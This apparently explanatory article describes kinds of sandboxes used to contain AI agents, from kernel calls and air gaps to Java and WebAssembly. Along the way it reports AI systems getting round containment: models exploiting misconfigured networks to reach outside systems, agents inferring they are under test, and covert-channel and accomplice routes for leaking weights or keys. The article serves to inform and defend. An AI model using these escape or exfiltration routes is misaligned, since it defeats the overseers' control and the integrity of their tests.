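# Five kinds of sandbox and how well they contain AI systems

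## What a sandbox does and what an AI container needs

In computer security, a sandbox is a mechanism that runs a program while limiting what the program can read, change or contact. Browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, and malware analysts open suspicious files in them. AI developers need them for agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can run commands and code. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use the word more loosely for simulators, digital twins (virtual models linked to a physical machine) and supervised trials, which set quite different boundaries. A driving simulator, for example, may not confine anything.

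Security sandboxes long predate AI agents, and many exist. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) sorts existing sandboxes into five categories: physical isolation, language-based sandboxes, operating-system process sandboxing, virtual machines and instruction-level emulation. It advises developers to build an AI container from as many of the five as feasible. An AI container, as the paper uses the term, consists of the sandboxes, monitoring and human procedures around an AI system under test.

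### From a Python script to the kernel

A Python script that reads a file and opens a network connection can do neither by itself. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware, including the disk and the network card, and all other programs. When the script reaches the line that opens the file, the Python interpreter makes a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. The processor stops running the interpreter, switches to a privileged mode and continues at a fixed entry point inside the kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the user who started the script may read it, and returns either a number that stands for the open file or an error. The network connection also requires system calls. One creates an endpoint, another supplies the server's address, and the kernel passes the data to the network card's driver.

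Everything else depends on that switch of mode. Saltzer and Schroeder explained it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) with a single "privileged state bit" in the processor. While the bit is off, a program cannot change the register that sets which part of memory it may use. The only instruction a program can use to turn the bit on also transfers control, in the same step, to the supervisor (the older word for a kernel) at an entry point chosen by the supervisor's designers. So a program can request privileged work, but its own code never runs with the privilege.

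Without a sandbox, the kernel checks only the user's permissions, so the script can read every file its user can read and contact any server the machine can reach. A sandbox adds a stricter rule somewhere between the line of Python and the disk or network card.

How well the rule holds depends on the sandbox's attack surface and its trusted computing base. The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that a confined program can reach and try to misuse. For the script, it includes the interpreter, the libraries the interpreter loads, every system call the kernel still accepts from the script, and the file and network code behind those calls. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the sandbox to hold. The two only partly overlap. The code that starts the machine is in the trusted computing base even if the script can't reach it. A Python library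 for handling text is in the attack surface but outside the trusted computing base when the kernel enforces the rule, because a bug in the library doesn't let the script do anything it couldn't already do.

Designers try to keep both small for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave, which is that inspecting a mechanism line by line is only practical when it has few lines. This inspection is necessary because a mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, when users aren't looking for such paths.

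### Least privilege and the confinement problem

The rule that a sandbox adds usually follows the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. If the script's job is to read one file and contact one server, it should have access only to that file and that server.

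Another principle in the same paper is that such a rule should refuse access by default and allow only what is explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and the user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, possibly without anyone ever noticing.

Least privilege cannot keep sensitive data from a program that needs them to do its job. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else wrote. The service must read the data, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass them on to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and noted that it is troublesome because a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a wrong answer, which appears in the service's output.

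Lampson then listed ways the service could leak data. It could store the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file, or send a message to another program. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which its owner will see. It could also exploit the locks that stop two programs from reading and writing a file at the same moment. The service opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and a program outside learns which by trying to open the same file. With two more files acting as clocks, this carries a steady stream of bits, although the service only opens and closes files it is allowed to read. In Lampson's last example, which needs no files, the service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running alongside it observes the changes in speed.

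Lampson sorted these routes into storage that the supervisor maintains, legitimate channels such as the bill, and what are still called covert channels. A covert channel is a path that was never meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would close every route. Lampson dismissed it as impractical because the program could not call even the supervisor, and without the supervisor it could do very little. He proposed instead to confine every program that the confined program calls, except those the customer trusts. The supervisor must be trusted because nothing beneath it can confine it. It must then make the program's use of each covert channel match a pattern the customer has fixed in advance, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating unneeded disk activity. This can use a lot of computing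 resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding option of limiting how many bits per second the channel can carry.

Lampson admitted a gap in this argument. The supervisor can block only the channels that somebody has thought of, and he didn't expect there to be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Any claim that a sandbox leaks nothing therefore covers only the known channels.

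### Six requirements for an AI container

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, applied the confinement problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a then hypothetical AI with human-level ability across most tasks. They imagined an AI trained to maximise its score in a Super Mario game. Human players had already found bugs in such a game that let them run their own code inside it. An AI that found the same bugs could raise its score far beyond what ordinary play allows, and might then look for flaws in the software that runs the game and in the server underneath. It could do this just to maximise its score, without being hostile. The scenario is a thought experiment, but it shows that testing whether an AI is safe may itself be unsafe.

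The paper's ideal is an AI that operates entirely as a series of pure, deterministic function calls, so the same input always produces the same output and nothing else in the world changes. Each of the paper's six requirements guards against a departure from that ideal.

1. The container should leave no input or output channel that its developers did not intend. Internet access is the obvious case. Babcock and colleagues add radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that linger in a disk's free space, and information that survives from one test to the next. Inputs matter as much as outputs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an agent in one of its own sandboxes and reported the result in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* From details of its surroundings the agent identified the institute by name and inferred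 the full name of an employee.

2. Logs and debugging information should be trustworthy. A programmer who inspects the AI's state should see the computation that took place, and not a display the AI has chosen. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a present-day counterpart, in which the log of everything an agent does sits outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs.

3. Checks on the running AI should be reliable. The paper's example is a tripwire that halts the program and notifies the developers if the AI enters a part of the computer it was designed not to explore. The AI should be unable to remove the tripwire or to study it in detail. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes a tripwire of this sort for its evaluations: a classifier that recognises attempts to probe or leave the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends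 the task and alerts a human.

4. Tests should be reproducible. Developers should be able to add measuring instruments, rerun the AI on the same inputs and get the same result, with all randomness coming from a recorded starting number. A modern agent test can miss this in mundane ways. *Sandboxing*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that the name of a ready-made software image can point to different contents after its publisher updates it, and recommends naming the exact version by its digital fingerprint. That fixes the files an agent starts with, though not the replies of the model.

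5. The hardware should return to a pristine state after a test. In particular the AI should never have the kind of access to a device that would let it rewrite firmware, the software stored in the device itself. Inspect, the institute's testing framework, deletes its sandboxes and their networks when a task ends, which restores the software but does nothing about firmware.

6. Tests should be isolated from each other, so that experiments on the same hardware cannot exchange information. Inspect gives every test case its own sandbox. It also refuses by default to let a sandbox write to folders on the surrounding machine, because an agent could use such a folder to loosen the restrictions on a later test.

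Much of this list protects the experiment more than the outside world. If an AI falsifies its own logs, the test is worthless even though the AI hasn't escaped. Singh and colleagues likewise count attacks on the test apparatus and its evidence as a separate threat. The need to protect the experiment is also why Babcock and colleagues did not consider unplugging the network cable sufficient. In 2016, they knew of no software that met all six requirements.

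### Five categories and the advice to adapt them

After the requirements, the 2017 paper covers five categories of sandboxing tools. They differ in where they interrupt the path from a program to the hardware, as the Python script shows. In the fourth row, the host is the machine that provides a virtual machine, and the guest is the system running inside it.

| Category | Examples in the 2017 paper | What happens to the script |
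|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | An air gap | The script reads its file as usual, but no network leads out of the machine. |
| Language-based sandboxes | The Java sandbox, with Lua and Python as candidates | The language gives the script no usable way to open the file or the connection. |
| Operating-system process sandboxing | Linux's seccomp, FreeBSD's Capsicum, the Chrome sandbox | The kernel refuses requests that the process gave up before the risky code started. |
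| Virtual machines | VirtualBox, QEMU | The script's system calls go to the guest's own kernel, which sees only the guest's files and virtual devices. |
| Instruction-level emulation | The malware analysis tool V2E | Software imitates the processor and can examine each instruction, at a heavy cost in speed. |

Babcock and colleagues grouped the tools this way because tools in the same category tend to share strengths and limitations. For the same reason, they preferred to combine tools from different categories. Nobody had designed any of these tools for AI containment, and many were hard to reconcile with AI development, which depends on graphics processors and on many machines working together. They also searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered within the previous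 two years, at a rate that suggested many more to come.

The paper recommends finding existing tools, adapting them to the AI threat and analysing them in that setting, because writing another sandbox from scratch would be premature. Most of the support for this comes from its remarks on evaluation. Anyone can invent a security system that they cannot break themselves, so confidence has to come from years of review by independent experts. A new sandbox would start with no such history, and its short list of known flaws would be little guide to how many it contained. The drawback of adapting a tool is that it brings design decisions made for another purpose. The nearest purpose was malware analysis, and Babcock and colleagues had already judged in 2016 that its requirements differ significantly from those of AI containment.

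The 2017 paper assumed that developers of a contained AI control all the information it learns from, so hiding the details of the container would work better than secrecy normally does in computer security. This assumption fits current models poorly because they are trained on large parts of the internet before anyone puts them in a sandbox. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, the agent used what it already knew about the institute's work to conclude that it was inside a test.

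### Confining the model or confining its tools

In both papers, the confined program is the AI itself. In the 2016 design, the running AI occupies the innermost layer. One way it could escape is through a flaw in its own software, where "thinking about" a particular number might trigger an error that lets it run arbitrary code. The 2017 paper describes a cluster of machines in one data centre, each running a piece of the AI next to a more privileged program that enforces the rules.

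In most agents now, the model instead runs on separate servers, often those of the company that made it. Another program, the harness, sends the task to the model as text. The model replies with text, which may name a tool and supply an input for it, such as the Python script and an instruction to run it. The harness runs the script in a sandbox and sends the output back to the model, which replies again. Throughout this loop the model produces only text, and the script makes the system calls. Inspect follows this pattern. According to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the framework sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

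Part of the reason is commercial. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can reach a closed model only through a controlled interface, so a tester could not put one in a sandbox even if that were desirable. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which makes the older arrangement of putting the model in the sandbox possible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, Inspect supports both, with connections to more than 20 model providers and to software for running models locally.

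The other reason is the risk of running everything in one space. Anthropic's hosted agent service began with the harness, the log and the agent's code together in a single OS container, a Docker-style package of processes that has a private view of the system but shares its host's kernel. Code written by the model therefore ran beside the service's credentials. According to Anthropic, an attacker who planted instructions in something the model read could have obtained those credentials just by getting the model to inspect its own environment, and could then have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the harness and the log out of the container and put the credentials where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. The change also made the service faster, because sessions no longer had to wait for a sandbox they might never use. The median delay before the first piece of a reply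 fell by roughly 60%.

OpenAI recommends the same division. In its *Sandbox Agents* guide, the harness handles approvals, audit logs and the recovery of interrupted work, while the sandbox holds files, commands and installed packages. The guide says that running the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for prototypes, but OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* objects that this puts the coordination of the agent in the same environment as the code the agent generates. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* tells developers to assume that someone will try to plant instructions and extract data.

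When the model itself runs inside the sandbox, the boundary encloses everything the AI does. But the attack surface then includes the large, complicated machine-learning libraries and graphics drivers that the model needs to run. The sandbox also holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a breakout could end with a working copy of the AI on another computer. Babcock and colleagues listed such copying among the things that would be useful to a wide range of AI systems. Tripwires and logs are on the same machines as the system they monitor, so they have to be protected from it.

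If the sandbox holds only the tools, a script that breaks out does not take the model with it. Operators can stop the harness to prevent further commands from arriving, but anything the script has already started keeps running. Logs and checks are easier to protect because they are outside the sandbox. The model is also outside, and the sandbox does not secure the servers that run it. Those servers need their own protection. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

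The harness is the next weak point. It holds credentials and a network connection, and it must read whatever comes back from the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute says a confined agent might use that data to attack Inspect's own code, and says it is working on mitigations. Developers can also accidentally run work outside the sandbox. In Inspect, a custom tool runs as part of the harness unless its author explicitly sends the work into the sandbox. The institute warns that the setting that cuts off the network applies only to processes inside the sandbox. A tester who uses this setting may therefore still be running a tool with full internet access.

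Some tools run in neither place. Model providers offer web search and code execution on their own machines, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply. *Isolation Levels*, documentation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tells testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

A sound sandbox can also fail because its settings are wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment connects only to the model's own interface.

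An agent can misuse whatever its sandbox permits, even when the sandbox is configured correctly. If the Python script is allowed to contact one server, it can send that server anything it has read. METR therefore advises testers to combine isolation with human approval in high-risk runs, so that a person reviews the agent's tool calls as they happen and can end the run.

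## Physical isolation: cutting the network connection

The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 began with a wrong network setting. An air gap removes the connection, so there is no such setting to get wrong. CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an air gap in its glossary as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection. Data cross only by hand and under human control. The requirement that no logical connection be automated rules out Wi-Fi, which joins machines without a cable.

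Firewalls, allow-lists and private networks also restrict what a Python script can contact, but they leave a working connection in place. A firewall is a device or program on that connection that drops traffic its rules forbid. The script's data still reach the firewall, so the firewall's own code is part of the attack surface, and one wrong rule lets the data through. An allow-list permits connections only to the destinations it names, but data can still leave through any server on the list. A private network gives its machines addresses that outside computers cannot contact directly, but most private networks have a gateway that lets their machines open connections to the internet, as a laptop at home does. On an air-gapped machine, the kernel may accept the script's system call, but there is no network path to the server.

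*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes servers that look air-gapped from the inside. NIST, the US standards institute, uses them to test outside teams' software for finding hidden malicious behaviour in AI models. While a team's OS container runs, the servers disable the part of the network that leads to the internet, and the virtual machine around the container can make no outgoing connections. But the test software automatically checks Google Drive for new submissions. The servers therefore fail both of CISA's conditions, and the isolation depends on the network setting working.

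Such settings do fail. In August 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no model that had broken through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources.

### How data cross the gap

An air-gapped computer that never received any data would be as useless as Lampson's totally isolated program, so every air gap needs a procedure for crossing it. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the simplest one, in which a person copies files to a USB drive or similar device, carries it to the isolated machine and plugs it in. The drive can bring in malicious code along with the files, and on the way back it can take out whatever the confined software has written to it.

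An inspection station is a separate machine that checks files before they enter the isolated network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a demanding version for AI companies. All outside data first arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools then screen text, images, sound and code for content designed to attack AI models, such as poisoned training data or jailbreak attempts (inputs written to make a model ignore its restrictions). Anything suspicious or ambiguous is quarantined, and human reviewers examine all of it or a sample. The company also records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can repeat the check when detectors improve.

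They will need to improve, because the same draft describes reliably detecting such content as an open research problem and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An inspection station therefore gives good control over when data enter but much weaker control over what they contain.

A data diode replaces the courier with a link that carries traffic in only one direction. In a typical optical design, one end has a transmitter but no receiver and the other has a receiver but no transmitter, so no change to the software can send anything back. In ordinary networking, the receiving computer confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats what got lost. Across a diode the sender gets no confirmation, so it has to add redundant data or send everything more than once, and it still cannot check whether a file arrived intact.

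A diode's direction determines what it protects. An inward diode can deliver packages and datasets to the isolated machine without letting anything leave through it, but it does not stop malicious code from entering. An outward diode can deliver logs to a monitoring machine while blocking commands from outside, but it does not stop secrets from leaving. Installing one of each restores a two-way connection. Even a single diode is a physical, automated link, so the machine behind it is not air-gapped under CISA's definition.

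NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in part, lists using hardware to enforce one-way data flows as one way to control where information travels. According to the catalogue, the more advanced products for moving data between security domains are generally not available off the shelf.

### Radio, sound, light and heat

A running computer gives off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and some of these emissions vary with the work it is doing. A program can therefore send signals by varying its workload, much as the service in Lampson's last example signalled by loading the machine. Babcock and colleagues raised this possibility for AI in 2016, and in 2017 they added that an AI could shape the graph of its power consumption. All these covert channels need a receiver close enough to pick up the variation or, for power, one attached to the same supply.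 Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emissions among the attack routes against AI companies, alongside digital access to air-gapped networks.

In laboratory demonstrations, the channels have carried a few bits per hour using heat, tens or hundreds of bits per second using sound and radio, and thousands of bits per second using light. Heat is slow because a machine takes minutes to warm up and cool down. Distance and background noise reduce all these rates.

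Each channel calls for its own countermeasure, and Thiergart and colleagues take most of theirs from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence:

- **Radio and power lines:** Shielding around the room and around the most sensitive racks blocks radio signals. Dedicated power conditioning hides variations in consumption from anyone measuring the supply outside. No wireless devices may enter.
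- **Sound:** The walls dampen it, and the rooms may contain no microphones.
- **Light:** The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Any such window must stay shut and have optical shielding. Cameras are banned.
- **Heat:** Distance from other machines is the obvious protection. The draft leaves open how far to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several protected areas share.

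In 2016, Babcock and colleagues noted that shielding against radio emissions existed but was mainly a military technology. The SL5 draft would make it a normal part of building a high-security AI data centre.

How much these leaks matter depends on the size of the secret. A covert channel that carries 100 bits per second can send a message of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits at 8 bits per character, in 80 seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it through the same channel would take about 2,500 years. Even a channel a thousand times faster would need two and a half years.

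The covert channel is therefore too slow to be a practical way to steal the weights of a large model, but it can easily leak short messages. Sending a 256-bit encryption key takes less than three seconds, and a thief with the key could read an encrypted drive stolen by other means. An AI could also use messages to recruit help. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that an AI's messages might reach people who don't understand the significance of a technical action such as plugging something in. An accomplice could carry out a one-terabyte drive in a pocket within minutes, while sending that much data through the covert channel would take more than a lifetime.

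### The SL5 standard and NIST's draft

The SL5 standard applies the same arithmetic to its network connections. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level on a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a form of insider threat, but it has no measures specific to them yet and relies on the overlap with defences against states.

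The draft prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and an outside network. The SL5 network is where a company develops, trains and internally runs its most capable models. It may span several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The air gap therefore surrounds the sites as a group rather than each site separately.

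The SL5 network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the systems that handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. It runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere in the network, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges.

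An enclave has to answer requests from the rest of the network, so hardware limits how many bits per second can leave instead of cutting the connection completely. A company that wants the theft of one terabyte to take at least ten years would set the limit at about 25,000 bits per second, which still lets out about 3,000 characters of text per second. The limit applies to all traffic, so it works even if the company doesn't recognise a theft.

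A busy company could use up such an allowance quickly. The draft suggests stripping the model's reasoning from its replies before they leave, sending summaries instead of full results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Anything larger must travel on encrypted physical media. This could make training one model across several sites infeasible, since the sites would have to exchange large weight updates. One speculative workaround in the draft is to carry the updates between sites once a day.

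The limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. It offers little protection for research ideas, which may fit on a few pages, although the standard lists AI research among the assets to protect. The company depends on the outer air gap and its staff to protect those ideas. The draft gives no figure for the limit and does not settle whether any long-distance link can be secure against attack by a state.

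*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) recommends much less isolation. NIST released it for comment in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239. It covers ordinary AI data centres, which fetch outside data for training and often while answering users. The draft says operators "sometimes" need physical air-gapping to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. For some high-security centres, it suggests limiting the data rate in both directions. Elsewhere, data transfer nodes move files between outside and internal storage, and the draft calls monitoring and logging at these nodes essential.

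An air gap does not restrict what insiders do within it, and in their draft Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors. They also describe the small management processor on each server's motherboard, which lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its operating system is not running. This processor usually has its own network, so a team that unplugs only the main network cable may leave a second connection in place.

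### What developers lose

AI developers constantly need files from the internet. A Python script may depend on dozens of packages published online. Inside an air gap, a package mirror, which is a local copy of an online package collection, can supply them. Staff download the packages on a connected computer, inspect them and carry them in. Updates, including security fixes, arrive late, and a developer who needs a package that the mirror lacks has to wait for the next delivery.

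Fetching each package on request through an egress proxy, a server that all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through, is more convenient. The proxy checks each request against an allow-list and forwards the permitted ones. However, this reconnects the sandbox to the network. Every request carries some information out, even if only the name of a package, and the proxy's own code becomes part of the attack surface. When several systems share the proxy, one flaw can expose them all. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, models in an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 got past their sandbox's network limits through a weakness in a shared package service and reached another company's systems.

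Remote access causes a similar problem. A developer who logs in from home needs a connection to the isolated machine, and anyone who takes over the developer's laptop can use that connection too. Thiergart and colleagues allow remote offices but place them inside the air gap, with the same physical protection as the data centre. This preserves the gap but considerably restricts how people work. Two authorised people must be present in a protected area at all times, visitors need an escort, and nobody may write and run code interactively in a weight enclave.

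Agents add a difficulty that did not arise in the 2016 and 2017 papers. A tester can disable the internet connection of the sandbox that runs an agent's commands, but the harness still needs its connection to the model. A true air gap has to enclose the model, the harness and the sandbox. Outside testers can build one around an open-weight model, but they would need the maker's cooperation to do so for a closed model.

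Many agent tasks also involve the live web. A tester can store copies of web pages on the isolated system, but they go out of date, and the agent cannot log in or submit forms as it would on the real sites. Anthropic accepted these limits in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after its models had behaved dangerously on real websites (KFBK News Radio, *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues*, 2026).

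Babcock and colleagues observed in 2016 that developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems. If someone plugs in a phone to download one missing file, the isolation ends. An air gap that staff find very inconvenient may therefore protect less than a well-run proxy that they have no reason to bypass.

### The 2016 objection

Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that even a perfectly maintained air gap reduces the number of channels but does nothing to preserve the integrity of the test data or the hardware. In 2017 they said the same of monitoring systems. Their six requirements for an AI container show where this criticism is right.

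**Unintended channels.** An air gap helps most here because it removes the internet as both an input and an output. Data can still pass through removable media, emissions and people, and through channels inside the machine, such as deleted files left on the disk.

Cutting the network, whether with a setting or by leaving out the cable, makes test results easier to reproduce because it protects them against contamination from outside. An agent with internet access may find a changed web page or a newer package on every run, and it may look up the answers to the test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports that NIST's servers keep submissions away from internet data and local data to ensure the integrity of the evaluation. Even without a network, two runs can still differ because of randomness inside the machine.

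**Trustworthy logs.** An AI that gains control of an air-gapped machine can rewrite the logs stored there as easily as on any other machine. Sending the logs to a separate machine through an outward data diode would help, because the AI could not alter entries that had already crossed. It could still send false entries after taking control.

**Reliable checks.** An air gap does not make tripwires on the same machine any less exposed, and it makes remote supervision harder. An outward data diode can send an alarm out but cannot carry a command to stop the test back in, so somebody has to be on site to halt the machine.

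**Secure reset.** The objection to relying on an air gap is strongest here. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system, persists when an administrator reinstalls it, and can even survive a disk replacement. An air gap stops altered firmware from contacting anyone over a network, but the firmware will still be on the machine if the laboratory later connects it to one. The SL5 draft separately addresses part of this problem by requiring AI chips in the weight enclaves to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed.

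**Isolation between tests.** An air gap does not restrict communication between experiments inside it. The 2017 design even assumes that the machines are connected to each other, though not to the internet. Data can also leak without a network. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of a graphics processor whose memory is not properly cleared after one task, so the next user may be able to read what is left. Separate air-gapped hardware for every experiment would prevent this, but few laboratories could afford it for tests that need many processors.

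## Language-based sandboxes: Java, WebAssembly, Lua and Python

A language-based sandbox confines a program before it makes any system call, unlike an air gap, which isolates the hardware and does not limit what a program does inside its own machine.

Babcock and colleagues called this the baseline strategy in 2016. A program that contains no calls to network functions should be unable to make network connections, however clever it is. The script below, in the small language Lua, counts the words in a text.

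```lua
local words = 0
for _ in text:gmatch("%a+") do
  words = words + 1
end
write("Words: " .. words)
```

Suppose an application runs this script and gives it only `text`, which holds the words to count, and `write`, a function that adds a line to a report. Neither can open a network connection. If somebody adds a line that calls `connect`, Lua doesn't find that name among those the script was given and stops with an error, so the kernel never receives a request that it would have to refuse.

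A language-based sandbox works only if the script cannot gain access it was not given. Memory safety means that a program can read and write only the memory that holds its own live data. Type safety means that it can use a value only as its type allows, so it cannot run a number as a function. C guarantees neither kind of safety. A C program that writes past the end of a list may overwrite the stored address of a function, and the next call to that function then runs something else, possibly network code that the program could not call by name. Babcock and colleagues therefore defined language-based sandboxes in 2017 by their use of a sound type system and memory safety, which together stop a program from introducing new code.

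Loopholes in language-based sandboxes had already been described in 2016. Much software is written in languages like C++, where common mistakes such as freeing the same memory twice can corrupt memory in exploitable ways. Rust and Haskell prevent most such mistakes, but programs in these languages usually call libraries that lack the same protection. Even replacing all those libraries would not be a complete defence, because a computation can cause a hardware glitch. Code running in a JavaScript interpreter had already corrupted memory through one such glitch, RowHammer.

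### The Java sandbox

Java brought language-based sandboxing to ordinary web users. From 1996, browsers could download applets, small Java programs embedded in web pages, and run them without trusting their authors. A Java compiler translates source code into bytecode, the instructions of an imaginary processor, and the Java Virtual Machine carries them out. Despite its name, this virtual machine runs a single program, not a whole operating system.

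Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes how the original sandbox worked. A bytecode verifier checked an applet's bytecode before it ran, because it might not have come from a trustworthy compiler, and rejected anything that broke the language's rules, such as using a number as a reference to an object. A class loader gave the applet its own set of class names, so it could not interfere with other programs by supplying a class with the same name as one of theirs. The Security Manager controlled access to files and the network. When an applet tried to open a file for writing, Java's file class checked with the Security Manager before making the system call, and the Security Manager raised an error.

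Unlike the word-counting script, the applet could refer to the class that opens files. Confining it therefore depended on a permission check in that class and in every other class that gave access to a resource.

*The Three Parts of the Default Sandbox*, in Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's 1999 book *Securing Java*, compares the verifier, the class loader and the Security Manager to links in a chain. It rejects the common description of them as three layers of defence, because that implies that two layers remain when one fails. For example, an applet that slipped past the verifier could break the type rules that the Security Manager relied on to protect its own data.

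Java 1.2 treated all code as untrusted by default, including programs on the user's own disk, and let users grant specific permissions to specific pieces of code. Because code without a permission could call code that had it, Java checked the whole chain of calls and allowed an action only if every piece of code in the chain had the permission. A plug-in that could not read files therefore could not get around the restriction by calling a trusted library to read one.

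Sometimes, however, the library has a good reason to read a file that the application isn't allowed to open, such as a font file it needs to display a document. Java let trusted code assert its own permission in such cases, so that the check ignored the callers further up the chain. Even getting the local time required this, because Java had to read its time-zone file. Wherever code did this, a mistake could give an attacker the library's privileges. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) traced 87 publicly available exploits to nine weaknesses. One of them was the confused deputy, which is trusted code that misuses its authority on behalf of a caller.

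OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the open-source project that develops Java, deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, warning developers that it would be removed. Browsers no longer ran the applets it was originally meant to restrict, and it could not stop attacks that use processor flaws to leak data across a language's boundaries. For ordinary applications, the permissions were too hard to get right. A developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program read also had to list permissions for everything else the program did. Library developers had to document the permissions their code needed, and application developers then had to grant those permissions to their own code too, so it was easier to grant every permission. The checks were also slow enough that Java left the Security Manager off by default.

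The Security Manager also made work for Java's maintainers. Over 1,000 methods in the Java libraries had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, according to *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024). The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods, although very few applications enabled the Security Manager and most of those granted all permissions. Since version 24 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), released in March 2025, trying to enable the Security Manager produces an error. JDK 26 then removed the programming interface for applets, according to OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes*.

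OpenJDK offers no replacement. Mullan and Buckley advise developers to confine Java programs from outside, with OS containers, hypervisors or kernel restrictions. So the 2017 paper's main example of a language-based sandbox is gone from current Java. The language is still memory-safe and type-safe. Guarding every resource separately had been feasible when Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, but it failed as the library kept growing.

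### WebAssembly step by step

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and servers can run. Compilers translate C, C++, Rust and other languages into a WebAssembly file, called a module, which a program called a runtime executes. A module has no built-in access to resources, so there is no such access for a Security Manager to restrict.

The runtime validates a module before running it. WebAssembly's *Security* explains that a module must declare all the functions it can call, with their input and output types. A call refers to a function by its number in that list, and a jump must land at a valid point within the same function. If a call's target is chosen while the program runs, the runtime checks that the target has the expected type. The runtime stores return addresses where the module cannot access them, so a faulty write cannot overwrite them.

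The module's data go into linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. A pointer in the original C program becomes a position in this block and cannot refer to anything else in the process. Take a module with the smallest unit of linear memory, 65,536 bytes, whose addresses run from 0 to 65,535:

- **In bounds:** An instruction reads four bytes at address 65,532. It touches bytes 65,532 to 65,535, which all exist, so the read succeeds. To find them, the runtime adds the address to the block's real starting point, which the module never sees.
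- **Out of bounds:** The same instruction at address 65,533 would also need byte 65,536, which lies outside the block. The result is a trap, which ends the module's execution at once and reports an error to the application.

An instruction can also add a fixed offset to an address. In 32-bit arithmetic, address 4,294,967,292 plus 8 wraps round to 4, which is in bounds. WebAssembly checks the full sum, 4,294,967,300, which is out of bounds, so this access traps as well.

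Checking every address in software would slow programs down. *Security*, from the documentation of the widely used runtime Wasmtime, describes a faster method. By default, Wasmtime leaves the addresses beyond the module's memory unmapped, so the processor raises a fault when the module tries to access them. It also places two gigabytes of unusable addresses before the memory, in case a compiler bug turns a large address into a negative one.

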